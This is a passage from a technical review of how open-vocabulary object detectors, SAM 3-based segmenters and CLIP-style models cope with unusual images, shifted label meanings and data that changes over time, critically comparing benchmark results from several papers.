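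The original photographs in COCO-DC seem to be easier than COCO as a whole, since OWL-ViT scores 16 points higher on them and YOLO-World 10. Grounding DINO, however, scores 8 points lower on them than its COCO result, which was taken from another source. It also does better on three of the four altered backgrounds than on the originals. Chhipa and colleagues credit its training, but better training would explain a small loss more easily than a gain of 4 points. Something specific to this set-up, such as a confidence threshold that discards weak boxes before scoring, may have made the original photographs hard for Grounding DINO.

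Effective robustness depends heavily on the baseline. If slight brightening lowers Grounding DINO's score by the same proportion as the other two detectors' scores, its score on undamaged COCO photographs would be about 30. Its effective robustness would then be 41.52 − 0.45 · 30 = 28, and it would detect objects much better in tattoos and sketches than in photographs. This is hard to believe, so the COCO-O and COCO-C runs may have used different settings too, and the figure of 19.7 is not reliable.

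### Comparisons that survive

The three detectors received the same COCO-O images and the same lists of object names, so Grounding DINO's lead on drawings does not depend on its baseline. It scores 44.9 on sketches, three times the score of either OWL-ViT or YOLO-World. The drops for those two detectors are also usable, but only as measures of how much worse they become at locating objects whose names are known.

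Independent results support Grounding DINO's robustness but give a lower score. *LLMDet* (2025), which introduces a newer open-vocabulary detector, reports 37.6 for Grounding DINO on COCO-O, about 4 points less than Chhipa and colleagues found. With the same COCO baseline of 48.4, its effective robustness is 15.8. The paper also reports that DINO, the fixed-category detector on which Grounding DINO builds, scores 49.0 on COCO but only 22.5 on COCO-O. This DINO is unrelated to the image-only training method of the same name.

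These two detectors are nearly equal on ordinary photographs but 15 points apart on unusual images, much like CLIP and the ResNet-101 on ImageNet. Their different image encoders probably explain only a small part of the gap. When Mao and colleagues put the newer type of encoder into Faster R-CNN, its effective robustness rose by 2.4 points. Training data is a more likely cause, and *LLMDet* describes COCO-O scores as highly dependent on it.

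Further training can widen the gap between ordinary and unusual images again. LLMDet started from MM-GDINO, an open version of Grounding DINO, and was trained further on data that included COCO. Its COCO score rose from 50.4 to 55.6, but its COCO-O score rose only from 34.0 to 36.1, so its effective robustness fell slightly. CLIP's effective robustness also fell, by far more, when OpenAI fitted a classifier to ImageNet.

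On damaged photographs, the safest comparison is between levels of severity for the same detector. These are averages over the 15 kinds of damage, calculated from the results of Chhipa and colleagues:

| Detector | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 5 | Lost from level 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 20.3 | 17.8 | 8.1 | 55% |
| YOLO-World | 26.7 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 64% |
| Grounding DINO | 22.5 | 20.5 | 14.1 | 31% |

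YOLO-World's scores at level 1 look out of line with those at the other levels. Under brightness changes, its score falls by 6.5 points between levels 1 and 2, then by only about 1 point per level. An early version of the paper covered only level 1, so the other levels may come from a later run with different settings. Grounding DINO still declines least when the comparison starts at level 2 to avoid this problem. Chhipa and colleagues write that YOLO-World leads at every level, but it comes last at level 5 in their tables.

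The kind of damage also matters. YOLO-World scores 0.6 at the highest level of pixelation but 23.4 at the highest level of brightness. OWL-ViT scores 27.3 on slightly compressed images and 26.4 on undamaged ones, so differences of about a point mean little.

### New scenes, and new examples in the prompt

*COUNTS* (2025) is a much larger dataset, with 222,234 images and 35 categories. It sorts real images into 14 groups by setting or condition, such as snow, water, dim light and occlusion (partly hidden objects). Many of the images came from existing datasets in which some objects had no boxes. *COUNTS* reports that missing boxes did little harm in training but distorted test results, so annotators redrew the boxes on 23,000 test and validation images.

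The first of its two benchmarks trains detectors on eight kinds of image and tests them on the other six. The two best detectors scored 38.4 and 38.9 on the familiar kinds, and both scored 21.3 on the new ones. All the detectors in this benchmark have fixed categories, so the result is only a point of comparison for open-vocabulary detectors. The drop in scores also doesn't show which errors increase. In stress tests from *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026), several models mostly failed by returning no box on everyday photographs, but mostly returned misplaced boxes on driving scenes.

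The second benchmark covers assistants that accept images. Nobody outside the companies knows what these models trained on, so the developers of *COUNTS* define the shift differently, as a mismatch between the worked examples in the prompt and the test image. In the main task, the model sees a red box around something and chooses its name from four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

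| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 59.1 |
| Two from the same kind of image | 65.4 | 68.9 |
| Two from a different kind of image | 58.9 | 34.6 |
| Two with a different mix of categories | 50.3 | 29.7 |
| Eight that link a category to an irrelevant feature | 60.9 | 60.2 |

Gemini gains 10 points from well-matched examples and loses 24 from examples of another kind of image. The developers suggest that it learns more from examples than GPT-4o does, whether they help or hurt. Many scores for individual groups of images are multiples of one seventh or one ninth, so some groups probably had very few questions. Gaps of a few points could easily be chance, but Gemini's 24-point loss is too large for that.

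The abstract of *COUNTS* gives accuracies of 56.7 per cent for GPT-4o and 28.0 per cent for Gemini 1.5. The paper's appendix shows that both figures come from tests with unrepresentative or misleading examples in the prompt. Both models score much higher when simply asked what is in the box, and a reader could easily mistake the abstract's figures for those scores.

The assistants did far worse when they had to draw the boxes. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 10.6 mAP and Gemini 8.2. With examples from a different kind of image, Gemini scored 0.0 in every group, which may mean that it returned coordinates in the wrong format or copied them from the examples. Newer assistants can draw boxes well. Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark*, updated in October 2026, lists 84.7 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra and up to 85.1 for Gemini 4 Argon. Roboflow uses different images and requires an IoU of only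 0.5, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the low box scores in *COUNTS* clearly reflect an earlier generation of assistants. It is less clear whether newer assistants still rely too heavily on unrepresentative examples.

### Do new styles and new categories compound?

COCO-O tests detectors on familiar categories in new kinds of images, while the rare LVIS categories test them on new categories in ordinary photographs. *ODOV* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) changes both the images and the categories. Its benchmark, OD-LVIS, has 46,949 images based on the LVIS validation set and keeps all 1,203 categories. The images come in nine artistic styles, such as watercolour and pencil sketch, and six imaging conditions, such as rain, blur and noise. In the standard set-up, a detector trains on ordinary photographs with boxes for 866 frequent and common categories, and the 337 rare categories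 are new to it at test time.

Scores are low throughout. The best existing detector, a large version of F-ViT, falls from 36.0 on ordinary LVIS to 22.2 on OD-LVIS. Zhang and colleagues write that the two kinds of shift interact, but their main results do not test this directly. A rough test is to compare how much of its score a detector loses on frequent and on rare categories. If the two changes were independent, the new styles would take about the same share from both. If they compounded, rare categories would lose a larger share. Each cell gives mAP on ordinary LVIS, then on OD-LVIS:

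| Detector | Frequent categories | Rare categories | Share lost (frequent / rare) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-ViT (small) | 29.8 → 17.8 | 26.8 → 13.2 | 40% / 51% |
| F-ViT (large) | 36.5 → 23.0 | 37.2 → 21.4 | 37% / 42% |
| OV-DQUO (large) | 28.5 → 16.4 | 39.5 → 21.2 | 42% / 46% |
| YOLOE | 36.5 → 13.7 | 29.1 → 6.8 | 62% / 77% |
| YOLO-World | 35.4 → 21.9 | 22.9 → 19.3 | 38% / 16% |
| DK-DETR | 40.2 → 21.1 | 22.2 → 15.3 | 48% / 31% |
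| RegionCLIP (large) | 36.9 → 19.5 | 22.0 → 12.4 | 47% / 44% |

The first four detectors show some compounding and the last three do not. Training data explains only part of the difference. F-ViT and OV-DQUO were trained without boxes for the rare categories, whereas DK-DETR was trained on all of LVIS, so those categories were uncommon for it but not new. However, YOLOE and YOLO-World were trained on the same datasets and show opposite patterns. MM-OVOD was also trained without boxes for the rare categories, but it lost less on them (27 per cent) than overall (38 per cent).

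The answer also depends on the choice of scale. YOLOE loses about 23 points on frequent categories and 22 on rare ones, so the compounding disappears when its losses are measured in points. Some of the ordinary LVIS scores may also come from earlier papers, since several detectors have gaps in that table, and Grounding DINO's COCO score shows that a borrowed baseline can be very misleading. Compounding is therefore plausible for detectors like F-ViT, but OD-LVIS does not establish it as a general rule. A cleaner test would run each detector on the same photographs before and after a change of style, with frequent and rare categories in both versions.

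Zhang and colleagues also tried to reduce the losses by changing the text. They had a language model describe each category without mentioning style or colour, such as "a large vehicle with long wings and a streamlined body" for an aeroplane. These descriptions raised the large F-ViT's score from 22.2 to 22.7. Their full method also extracts a summary of the image's style and combines it with the text vector, which raised the score to 23.6. The same method scores 37.1 on ordinary LVIS, so most of the loss remains even with text adapted to the image.

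## SAM 3 when images or label meanings change

Pei and colleagues tested whether better text vectors could help SAM 3, Meta's phrase-prompted segmenter, on datasets that differ from its training data. They describe how it fails under data drift and concept drift. Data drift occurs in iSAID, a set of aerial photographs, where SAM 3 misses planes seen from above and mislabels other things. Concept drift occurs with "mouse", which means only the computer accessory in the COCO-Object dataset, although SAM 3 also masks the animal.

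The ConceptBank method handles both conditions by giving each category a new text vector and leaving SAM 3's weights unchanged.

### Choosing phrases by the masks they produce

ConceptBank needs images from the target dataset in which people have already outlined the objects. It then works in three steps:

1. **Class prototypes.** It cuts out labelled examples of each category and uses SAM 3 to compute a vector for each one, averaged over the pixels inside the annotated mask. The average of these vectors, rescaled to length 1, is the category's prototype.
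2. **Representative samples.** It keeps the ten examples closest to the prototype and drops the rest, which removes unusual or badly outlined objects.
3. **Fusion of phrases.** A GPT model reads the dataset's documentation and writes alternative phrases for the category. SAM 3 tries each phrase on the ten examples, and the phrases whose masks best match the annotations get the most weight.

The match is measured by the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If phrase m has text vector eₘ and average Dice score sₘ, the new vector is

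e = Σₘ wₘ eₘ

where the weights wₘ are a softmax of the Dice scores with temperature τ.

The prototype only helps select examples. The final vector is a blend of the GPT model's phrases, so ConceptBank can correct SAM 3 only as far as some blend of them allows.

Here is how the weights might look for "mouse", with invented Dice scores and τ = 0.1:

| Phrase | Dice score on computer mice | Weight |
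|---|---|---|
| computer mouse | 0.90 | 58% |
| mouse | 0.86 | 39% |
| pointing device | 0.60 | 3% |

"Mouse" keeps a large weight because it works well on pictures of computer mice. Pei and colleagues' published pseudocode scores phrases only on examples that contain the category, so a phrase's score does not drop if it also matches animals in other images. If the blended vector does not match the animal, that is probably mostly because the documentation led the GPT model to suggest "computer mouse".

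### How much the scores improved

The table gives mean IoU in per cent for plain SAM 3, which receives only the category names, and for SAM 3 with ConceptBank. It shows five of the eight natural-scene datasets and all four aerial ones:

| Dataset | Plain SAM 3 | With ConceptBank | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Object | 65.4 | 67.9 | 2.5 |
| Pascal Context (59 names) | 50.0 | 63.0 | 13.0 |
| COCO-Stuff | 33.3 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
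| Cityscapes (streets) | 62.3 | 75.1 | 12.8 |
| ADE20K | 31.8 | 43.3 | 11.5 |
| **Average of eight natural-scene sets** | 57.5 | 67.1 | 9.6 |
| LoveDA | 35.6 | 49.4 | 13.8 |
| Potsdam | 54.1 | 60.5 | 6.4 |
| Vaihingen | 49.1 | 63.0 | 13.9 |
| iSAID | 17.7 | 35.4 | 17.7 |
| **Average of four aerial sets** | 39.1 | 52.1 | 13.0 |

Pei and colleagues also switched on the parts of the method one at a time. In that experiment, the complete method scores 64.7 on natural scenes instead of 67.1. The eight individual scores do average 67.1, so the discrepancy is not an arithmetic error. The appendix repeats 64.7 for the default settings, lists no other settings that score higher, and doesn't explain the difference. The gain on natural scenes is therefore either 7.2 or 9.6 points. The aerial average is 52.1 in both places.

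Richer wording helped SAM 3 only slightly without the labelled examples. Giving it all the GPT model's phrases raised its score by 0.5 points on natural scenes and 3.1 on aerial images, and phrases from a Gemini model gave almost the same result. Most of the improvement came from using annotated masks to decide which examples and phrases to rely on.

ConceptBank's results are therefore not zero-shot. It used up to about 40 annotated objects per category for the natural-scene datasets and about 400 for the aerial ones, all from the training split of the dataset it was tested on. Pei and colleagues call the method "parameter-free" because it trains no weights, but it still needs people to outline objects. Many of the systems it outscores had no labelled images from the target dataset.

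The gain also depends on how plain SAM 3 is run, because its masks for all the names have to be combined into a single labelled image. SegEarth-OV3, another system built on SAM 3, combines them differently and uses category names rewritten by hand. It averages 63.0 on natural scenes and 48.4 on aerial images, achieving more than half of ConceptBank's improvement in both cases. *TAG* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs unadapted SAM 3 with the original names but, like SegEarth-OV3, weights each mask by SAM 3's estimate of how likely the category is to be present. This version scores 27.6 on iSAID, 10 points above the baseline in the table. Against that score, ConceptBank's gain on iSAID would be about 8 points instead of 17.7.

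### Which kind of drift did ConceptBank repair?

A higher score does not show whether ConceptBank adapted to unfamiliar images or to a different labelling rule, because both changes alter the same vectors and raise the same score. For example, if a new vector for "building" works better on aerial photographs, it may have moved towards "rooftop", which describes how buildings look from above, or towards whatever the annotators decided to count as a building.

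Comparing the two groups of datasets does not separate the explanations either, because the images, names and instructions all change together in the aerial sets. The natural-scene sets are mostly ordinary photographs, so unfamiliar images are a less likely cause of SAM 3's errors there, but these sets also differ in how many names they have and how much the names overlap. COCO-Object, the source of the mouse example, gained the least of the twelve datasets. One ambiguous name out of 80 has little effect on the mean, especially if few of the photographs show live mice.

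A direct test would need the same photographs labelled twice, with "mouse" covering only the accessory in one version and both meanings in the other. ConceptBank could build a vector from each version. If SAM 3's masks then matched the labels each vector was built from, the method would have repaired concept drift, because only the meaning of "mouse" would differ between the versions.

Dabaja and Celik (2026), in *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, describe SAM 3's ability to generalise to top-down views as still largely unquantified, so more evidence on aerial images would also help.

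### A cushion that the model calls a pillow

Zhu and colleagues separated SAM 3's naming errors on ADE20K from errors in its masks. They kept the masks but replaced the category names with the correct ones, which raised mean IoU by 47.2 points. Giving SAM 3 perfect regions to name instead lowered the score below that of the original system. Naming is therefore the main problem on ADE20K, as it was for the CLIP-based segmenter of Liang and colleagues.

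In one example from Zhu and colleagues, SAM 3 outlines a cushion almost perfectly, with an IoU of 93.2 per cent, but labels it "pillow". They count this as a failure to recognise the concept, but it could equally be a difference in usage, since many people would call the object a pillow. Their experiment cannot distinguish the two because it treats the reference labels as correct, and so corrects both real mistakes and disputed names. The 47.2 points are therefore an upper limit on what better recognition could add.

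Pei and colleagues acknowledge that ConceptBank cannot fully resolve subjective labelling rules. They write that the boundary between concept drift and inconsistent annotation is "ill-posed" when definitions are ambiguous, overlap or differ between datasets.

Two datasets might each contain 100 similar objects lying on sofas. Dataset A's annotators label 70 of them "cushion" and 30 "pillow", and dataset B's annotators do the opposite. The probability of "cushion" given such an image is 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, so by the usual formula this is concept drift. But the labels would be the same whether B's instructions defined "pillow" more broadly, or neither dataset had instructions and B's annotators happened to include more people who say "pillow".

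ConceptBank would move B's vector towards "pillow" either way, and its score on B would rise. In the first case it has learned a rule that will still hold for new images, but in the second it has learned one group of annotators' habits, and the gain could vanish when someone else labels the next batch. Having a second team label the same images under the same instructions would help distinguish the two cases. If two teams working on B disagree as much as A and B do, differences between annotators could explain the disagreement without a change in the rule. Most segmentation datasets have only one set of labels, so this comparison is rarely possible.

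### Street scenes with new weather and new objects

*Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (Zhao, Zang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that changes both the conditions and the categories. Segmenters train on street scenes labeled with only seven categories (road, sidewalk, building, vegetation, sky, person and car) and are then tested on other street datasets, each with 10 to 41 category names. The main comparison covers segmenters based on CLIP-style encoders and does not include SAM 3.

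The table shows mean IoU for two of them after training on 2,975 photographs from Cityscapes. CAT-Seg compares every part of the image with every name and then smooths the resulting similarity maps. S²-Corr, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, is designed to keep errors in one part of a map from spreading to the rest:

| Test images | Names | CAT-Seg | S²-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC: extreme weather | 19 | 48.5 | 54.3 |
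| BDD: varied light and weather | 19 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| Mapillary: streets around the world | 19 | 50.8 | 60.0 |
| ACDC with added objects | 41 | 59.2 | 62.0 |
| BDD with added objects | 41 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Mapillary, with other categories | 30 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| ROADWork: construction zones | 10 | 39.5 | 41.9 |

CAT-Seg does better on the ACDC images with 41 names than with 19, although a longer list should be harder. The 22 extra categories include zebras, umbrellas and robots, which were added to the street scenes with the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. If the original 19 categories still average 48.5, the added ones must average about 68. The generator itself uses a CLIP-type text encoder to create images from text, and people removed the distorted results, so these objects probably match their names unusually well. The real objects in ROADWork, such as traffic cones and arrow boards,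 are probably a better test of how well the segmenters handle new categories.

ROADWork also renames some familiar objects. Its ten names include "worker", "police officer" and "police vehicle" but neither "person" nor "car". A segmenter that learned to label everyone in a street "person" has to divide people by occupation. The low scores on ROADWork may therefore reflect different label meanings as well as unfamiliar objects.

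Zhao and colleagues emphasise the effect of unfamiliar images. CAT-Seg scored 31.6 on the three 19-name test sets after training on 118,000 general photographs with 171 categories, and 49.3 after training on the seven Cityscapes categories. The general categories included 17 of the 19 test names, so training on those names was not enough to reach the higher score. But training on Cityscapes also showed CAT-Seg how annotators of driving datasets separate, say, a road from a sidewalk, and the three test sets use Cityscapes' list of 19 categories. Better-matched labelling rules could therefore explain part of the gain.

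Another of their experiments makes it possible to compare the effect of the images with that of the labels. They also trained S²-Corr on rendered scenes from a video game. These are its average scores on BDD and Mapillary with 19 names:

| Training data | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Rendered scenes, 7 labelled categories | 51.8 |
| Real photographs, 7 labelled categories | 56.6 |
| Rendered scenes, 19 labelled categories | 64.7 |

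Switching from rendered scenes to photographs added about 5 points, even though there were far fewer photographs. Labelling the other 12 categories in the rendered scenes added about 13 points. For these segmenters, labelled examples of a category helped more than realistic images. The result does not show whether the examples mainly taught S²-Corr what a "rider" or "terrain" looks like or which things the annotators include under those labels.

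### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, using only the unlabelled images it receives. TENT, a widely used method, changes a small set of the model's weights to make its predictions more confident. It does this by lowering the entropy of its predictions, H(p) = −Σ p log p, which is zero when one name has all the probability.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Inference to Adaptation*, compared TENT with their own method, ORIGIN, on digitally corrupted images. Accuracy for one CLIP model is in per cent:

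| Test images | No adaptation | TENT | ORIGIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 with fog | 70.6 | 80.4 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR10 with Gaussian noise | 37.7 | 15.2 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR10, all 15 corruptions | 61.1 | 61.9 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR100, all 15 corruptions | 35.8 | 37.2 | 50.6 |
| ImageNet, all 15 corruptions | 24.5 | 25.3 | 33.4 |

TENT helps when most of CLIP's predictions are already correct, as they are in fog. Under heavy noise, most of them are wrong, and TENT makes CLIP more confident in them. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, so the average changes little.

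ORIGIN instead improves the model's own predictions, then trains the model on them as pseudo-labels. In one test on CIFAR100, Yu and colleagues used CLIP's ordinary predictions as pseudo-labels, and accuracy fell from 35.8 to 18.0 per cent. Their improved predictions were only 3 percentage points more accurate before training, but training on them in the same way raised accuracy to 49.5 per cent.

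The improvement relies partly on the assumption that images are spread evenly across categories, because ORIGIN divides each batch of images equally among the names. This suits the CIFAR and ImageNet test sets, which have the same number of images in every category. The assumption would fail for a wildlife camera that mostly photographs foxes, and ORIGIN might then label some of the foxes as other animals.

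Segmenters can fail more completely, because each image contains many small patches to label. In *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an existing entropy-based method to adapt a CLIP-based segmenter to a long series of corrupted photographs. The segmenter went from using nearly all of its 20 categories at the start to using between one and three after about 500 updates.

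Entropy alone allows this collapse. If the segmenter labels every patch "sky" with complete confidence, the average entropy of its predictions is zero, the best possible value. Doloriel and colleagues therefore add a second term that rewards variety across the batch. With N patches and predictions pᵢ, the two quantities are

average uncertainty = (1/N) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

variety = H((1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ)

If the model is certain that one patch is "sky" and another is "road", the average uncertainty is zero but the variety is log 2. If it is certain that both are "sky", the variety is also zero. Another term keeps the image vectors close to the text vectors they originally matched.

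With these additions, the segmenter's mean IoU was higher than without adaptation by more than 8 points on the corrupted photographs, 9 on the aerial images of LoveDA and 3 on foggy streets. On corrupted underwater images, one of the two versions still did worse than no adaptation. Doloriel and colleagues note that the variety term assumes the list of names still suits the new images. They did not test mismatched vocabularies, which they leave to future work.

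The same approach can be applied to SAM 3 itself. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Alignment Contrast and Long-Short Prompt Memory for Test-Time Adaptation of SAM3*, adjusted only the text vector for "the prostate" or "the skin lesion" as medical images arrived. For each image, their method makes several altered copies and picks the one whose mask fits the text best compared with the background:

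C = sim(masked region, text) − sim

It then uses SAM 3's mask for that copy as a temporary label. The average Dice score rose from 70.8 to 74.0 per cent on prostate scans and from 76.3 to 82.3 per cent on skin lesions. TENT gained less than half a point on either, and another existing method slightly lowered the score on skin lesions. All the prostate images showed the prostate, so the experiment did not test whether adaptation makes SAM 3 more likely to mask something when the object is absent.

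This method would not help with "mouse". A mask around a live mouse fits the word well, so C would be high and the update would reinforce the meaning that COCO-Object's annotators excluded.

A second model can supply some of the missing labels. Zhu and colleagues trained a small add-on for SAM 3, with 3.1 million weights, using only lists of the categories present in each training image. In one version people supplied the lists, and in the other Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, did so. Mean IoU is in per cent:

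| Source of the lists | ADE20K | Cityscapes | iSAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SAM 3 unchanged) | 37.5 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen | 47.0 | 78.1 | 57.4 |
| People | 52.7 | 80.3 | 61.4 |

Qwen's lists brought most of the improvement, and all three scores with them are higher than those of ConceptBank, which required outlined objects. The add-on is trained on a target dataset in advance rather than adapted during use, and it did not always help when Zhu and colleagues moved it to new categories. The human lists were still better than Qwen's by 2 to 6 points. Some of that gap must come from Qwen missing objects or listing ones that weren't there. Some may come from the annotators' rules, because Qwen was given the category names and a short description of the scene but not the rules for what each name covered.

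## Models trained on the past: concepts that change over time

A model's training data ends at some date, but people go on using the model for years. OpenAI's CLIP learned from web images collected up to 2020, so anything that appeared later is new to it. Later data can differ from training data in three ways:

| What changes | Example | Part of the test affected |
|---|---|---|
| New objects appear | The Xiaomi SU7, an electric car that went on sale in 2024 | Images, and usually names |
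| Familiar objects look different | Laptops in 2020 compared with 2008 | Images |
| Familiar words cover new things | "Tablet" for a touchscreen computer | The labelling rule |

Only the last of these is concept drift in the narrow sense. A lower score on later data could come from any of them.

### Putting dates on billions of captions

In *TiC-CLIP*, Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues (2023) added dates to 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022. The pairs come from Common Crawl, an archive that saves copies of web pages roughly once a month, and each pair's date is the month of the first copy that contains it. A picture may have been online for some time before that, so Garg and colleagues looked up the true upload dates of 10,000 Flickr images and found that images with later Common Crawl dates had generally been uploaded later.

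Each year has two kinds of test. In the retrieval test, the model has to match an image to its caption, or a caption to its image, among 4,000 pairs from the same year. Captions can mention anything people were writing about at the time, so the score combines the effects of all three kinds of change.

The classification test uses only ImageNet's category names. Garg and colleagues took image-caption pairs whose captions contained exactly one of those names, then kept those with captions similar enough to the category's definition. They did not use CLIP to make this selection, to avoid favouring pictures it already handled well. Because the list of names is fixed, a new kind of object can enter the test only if it falls under an existing name.

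### OpenAI's CLIP on later data

On retrieval tasks using data from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's CLIP scored about 8 per cent lower than open models trained on data up to 2022. This gap did not appear on the standard altered versions of ImageNet, where OpenAI's models were slightly more robust than the open ones.

The open models may have had an advantage because their training data, like the test data, came from Common Crawl. Garg and colleagues retrained such models without the test pairs and saw the same trends, which rules out memorised test items as the cause. General familiarity with Common Crawl pages could still help, but it should help on the 2014–2016 tests too. The gap was much larger on the recent tests, so age is the more likely cause.

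The gap widened for captions that mention "covid", but on pictures from Flickr it was about as small for new images as for old ones. The text encoder may not have learned the word "covid", and a caption containing it might accompany a photograph of something familiar, such as an empty street or a politician at a lectern. The covid result therefore does not show that CLIP fails to recognize new objects.

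In the classification test, the loss averaged about 1 per cent over all categories. It was larger for motor vehicles, but Garg and colleagues report it as 4 per cent in the main text and 7 per cent in the appendix. Most of ImageNet's categories seem to age slowly, so a benchmark with a fixed list of old category names will miss much of what goes out of date.

### What yearly updates cost

The usual way to bring a model up to date is to train a new one from scratch on all the data so far. If the first year's training costs C, the second costs 2C, the third 3C, and so on. Over T years the total is

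C + 2C + … + TC = T(T + 1)/2 · C

For the seven yearly steps from 2016 to 2022, this comes to 28C. Garg and colleagues compared it with continuing to train the previous year's model, which takes C of compute a year, or 7C in total. They varied the amount of replay, which means training again on old data.

The table shows results for a version with about a billion pairs before filtering. ImageNet accuracy is that of the final model. The other columns give the percentage of retrieval queries for which the right match came first, averaged over the models from all seven years:

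| Training each year | Total cost | ImageNet | Earlier years | Same year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue on new data only | 7C | 44.7 | 52.6 | 58.4 | 41.1 |
| Continue, with a limited sample of old data | 7C | 47.7 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 41.4 |
| Continue, with all old data | 7C | 48.9 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 41.2 |
| The same, with about 50% more compute | 10.5C | 53.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
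| Start again from scratch | 28C | 53.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 41.8 |

Without replay, the model performs well on data from the current year but loses performance on data from earlier years. Replaying all the old data recovers most of that loss. With 50% more compute, this approach nearly matches full retraining while still using well under half as much compute. Replaying only a limited sample of the old data works almost as well for retrieval, which matters to developers who are not allowed to keep old data indefinitely.

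Replay makes little difference to scores on later years, where all five are within a point of each other. Old data can help a model recover what it has forgotten, but it contains little information about later years.

The columns are harder to compare with one another. The 2016 model is tested on six later years and the 2021 model on only one, so the "later years" average comes mostly from models early in their training. Part of the gap of about 17 points between "same year" and "later years" comes from this rather than from the passage of time.

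The choice of training data can also bias a model towards the past. One popular filter uses existing CLIP models to select pairs, and Garg and colleagues found that it kept a larger share of old data than of new. They report that models trained on the filtered data did 6 per cent better on standard tests but over 5 per cent worse on retrieval tests that use time-stamped data. However, in their table for continued training at the largest scale, the filtered model also does better on retrieval, by 68.5 to 55.5 per cent on the current year, so it is unclear how much harm the filter does.

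### Cars change more than lions

Pégeot, Feillet and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, isolated the change in images much better. Their dataset, VCT-107, has 951,176 Flickr photographs of 107 kinds of object, in five two-year periods from 2007–2008 to 2019–2020. To keep the labelling consistent, annotators used the same written definition of each class for every period, and three of them had to agree on each test image. New objects are mostly excluded because each class needed at least 100 training images in every year.

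Pégeot and colleagues kept each image encoder unchanged, fitted a classifier to 200 labelled photographs per class from one period, and tested it on all five. Accuracy generally fell as the gap between the periods grew, whether the test images were newer or older. These are the largest drops:

| Image encoder | Largest drop in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories | 9.0 |
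| DINOv2 (trained on images alone) | 7.2 |
| Trained on the larger ImageNet-21k | 6.7 |
| CLIP | 5.5 |

CLIP's smaller drop is weak evidence of how well it would handle images newer than its training data, because that data extended to 2020 and so covered all five periods. The classifier, which had learned from two years of photographs, was the part that went out of date. This may also be why Pégeot and colleagues found a clear effect of time on Flickr images, while Garg and colleagues, who used CLIP without fitting a classifier, found almost none.

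Human-made objects changed more than animals and plants. A lion in 2020 looks like a lion in 2007, but cars, laptops and skyscrapers have new designs. Some of the change in the pictures comes from better cameras and different people joining Flickr, not from new designs. Old designs also still appear, since people upload photographs of vintage cars.

Image encoders learn what different periods look like. *A Matter of Time* (2025) tested how well vision-language models can date the objects in photographs. One of the best models was off by less than three years on average for cars and mobile phones, but by more than 30 years for musical instruments and weapons. According to the paper, this is because cars and phones have been photographed more in recent times, and because many instruments and weapons are older than photography and have no clear date of first appearance.

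Pégeot and colleagues also tried methods that update a classifier period by period without storing old photographs. The best averaged 94.8 per cent across all periods, slightly above the 94.1 per cent achieved by storing every old photograph. As with replay in CLIP, the updates helped with past periods but not with future ones.

### Telling the unfamiliar from the merely newer

If familiar objects gradually change their appearance, a system that flags unfamiliar inputs may start to flag new cars as well as things it has never seen. Naiknaware and Sekeh (2026), in *T-QPM*, tried to prevent this with a method built on an unchanged CLIP model. It expects a caption with each test image and combines four scores:

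score = A + β·B − γ·C − η·D

A measures how well the image matches the known category names. B measures how typical the image is of labelled photographs from the same period. C and D make the same two comparisons with the caption in place of the image. Naiknaware and Sekeh subtract C and D because they think a caption that fits the known categories can accompany an image that does not. The method learns only β and η, and it updates its estimate of a typical image in each period. The threshold for rejecting an image stays at its first-period value.

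One of their tests uses CLEAR100, a set of dated photographs in ten periods, as the familiar data and COCO as the unfamiliar data. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the detector accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones, so lower is better:

| Method | Second period | Eighth period |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| LoCoOp | 24.8 | 30.8 |
| DPM | 41.5 | 46.7 |
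| T-QPM | 17.4 | 20.5 |

These figures should be treated with caution. MCM's error rate rises by exactly 8.2 points between the two periods with each of the five sets of unfamiliar images, and LoCoOp's by exactly 6.0. When Naiknaware and Sekeh switch to a smaller CLIP model, all of these error rates rise by exactly 2.0 points. Separate measurements on different images would hardly ever agree so closely. T-QPM's figure for the second period is also inconsistent: it is 17.4 in the main comparison and 10.3 in a later analysis of what appears to be the same setting.

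The comparison with MCM would be uneven even if the figures were sound, because T-QPM receives captions and new labelled photographs in each period and MCM uses neither. The category names are also fixed, and CLEAR's photographs date from 2004 to 2014, before OpenAI collected CLIP's training data. The experiment therefore concerns changes in appearance within years that CLIP's training data already covered.

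### Recent news and new products

Tests of newer assistants mostly cover particular people, products and events. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SU7, a new car that a model wrongly attributes to Porsche. The model can recognize it as a car, which is still the right category, but fails to identify which car it is.

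Jiang and colleagues collected 9,422 news items and new Wikipedia entries from 2024 onward and used them to test two models released in 2023. LLaVA-1.5 answered 4.9 per cent of the questions correctly, and Qwen-VL-Chat answered 5.8 per cent. Further training on the new material raised LLaVA's score to 18.0 per cent at best and damaged some of its older abilities, though replaying old data limited the damage. Looking up related material for each question worked better, with a score of 40.7 per cent.

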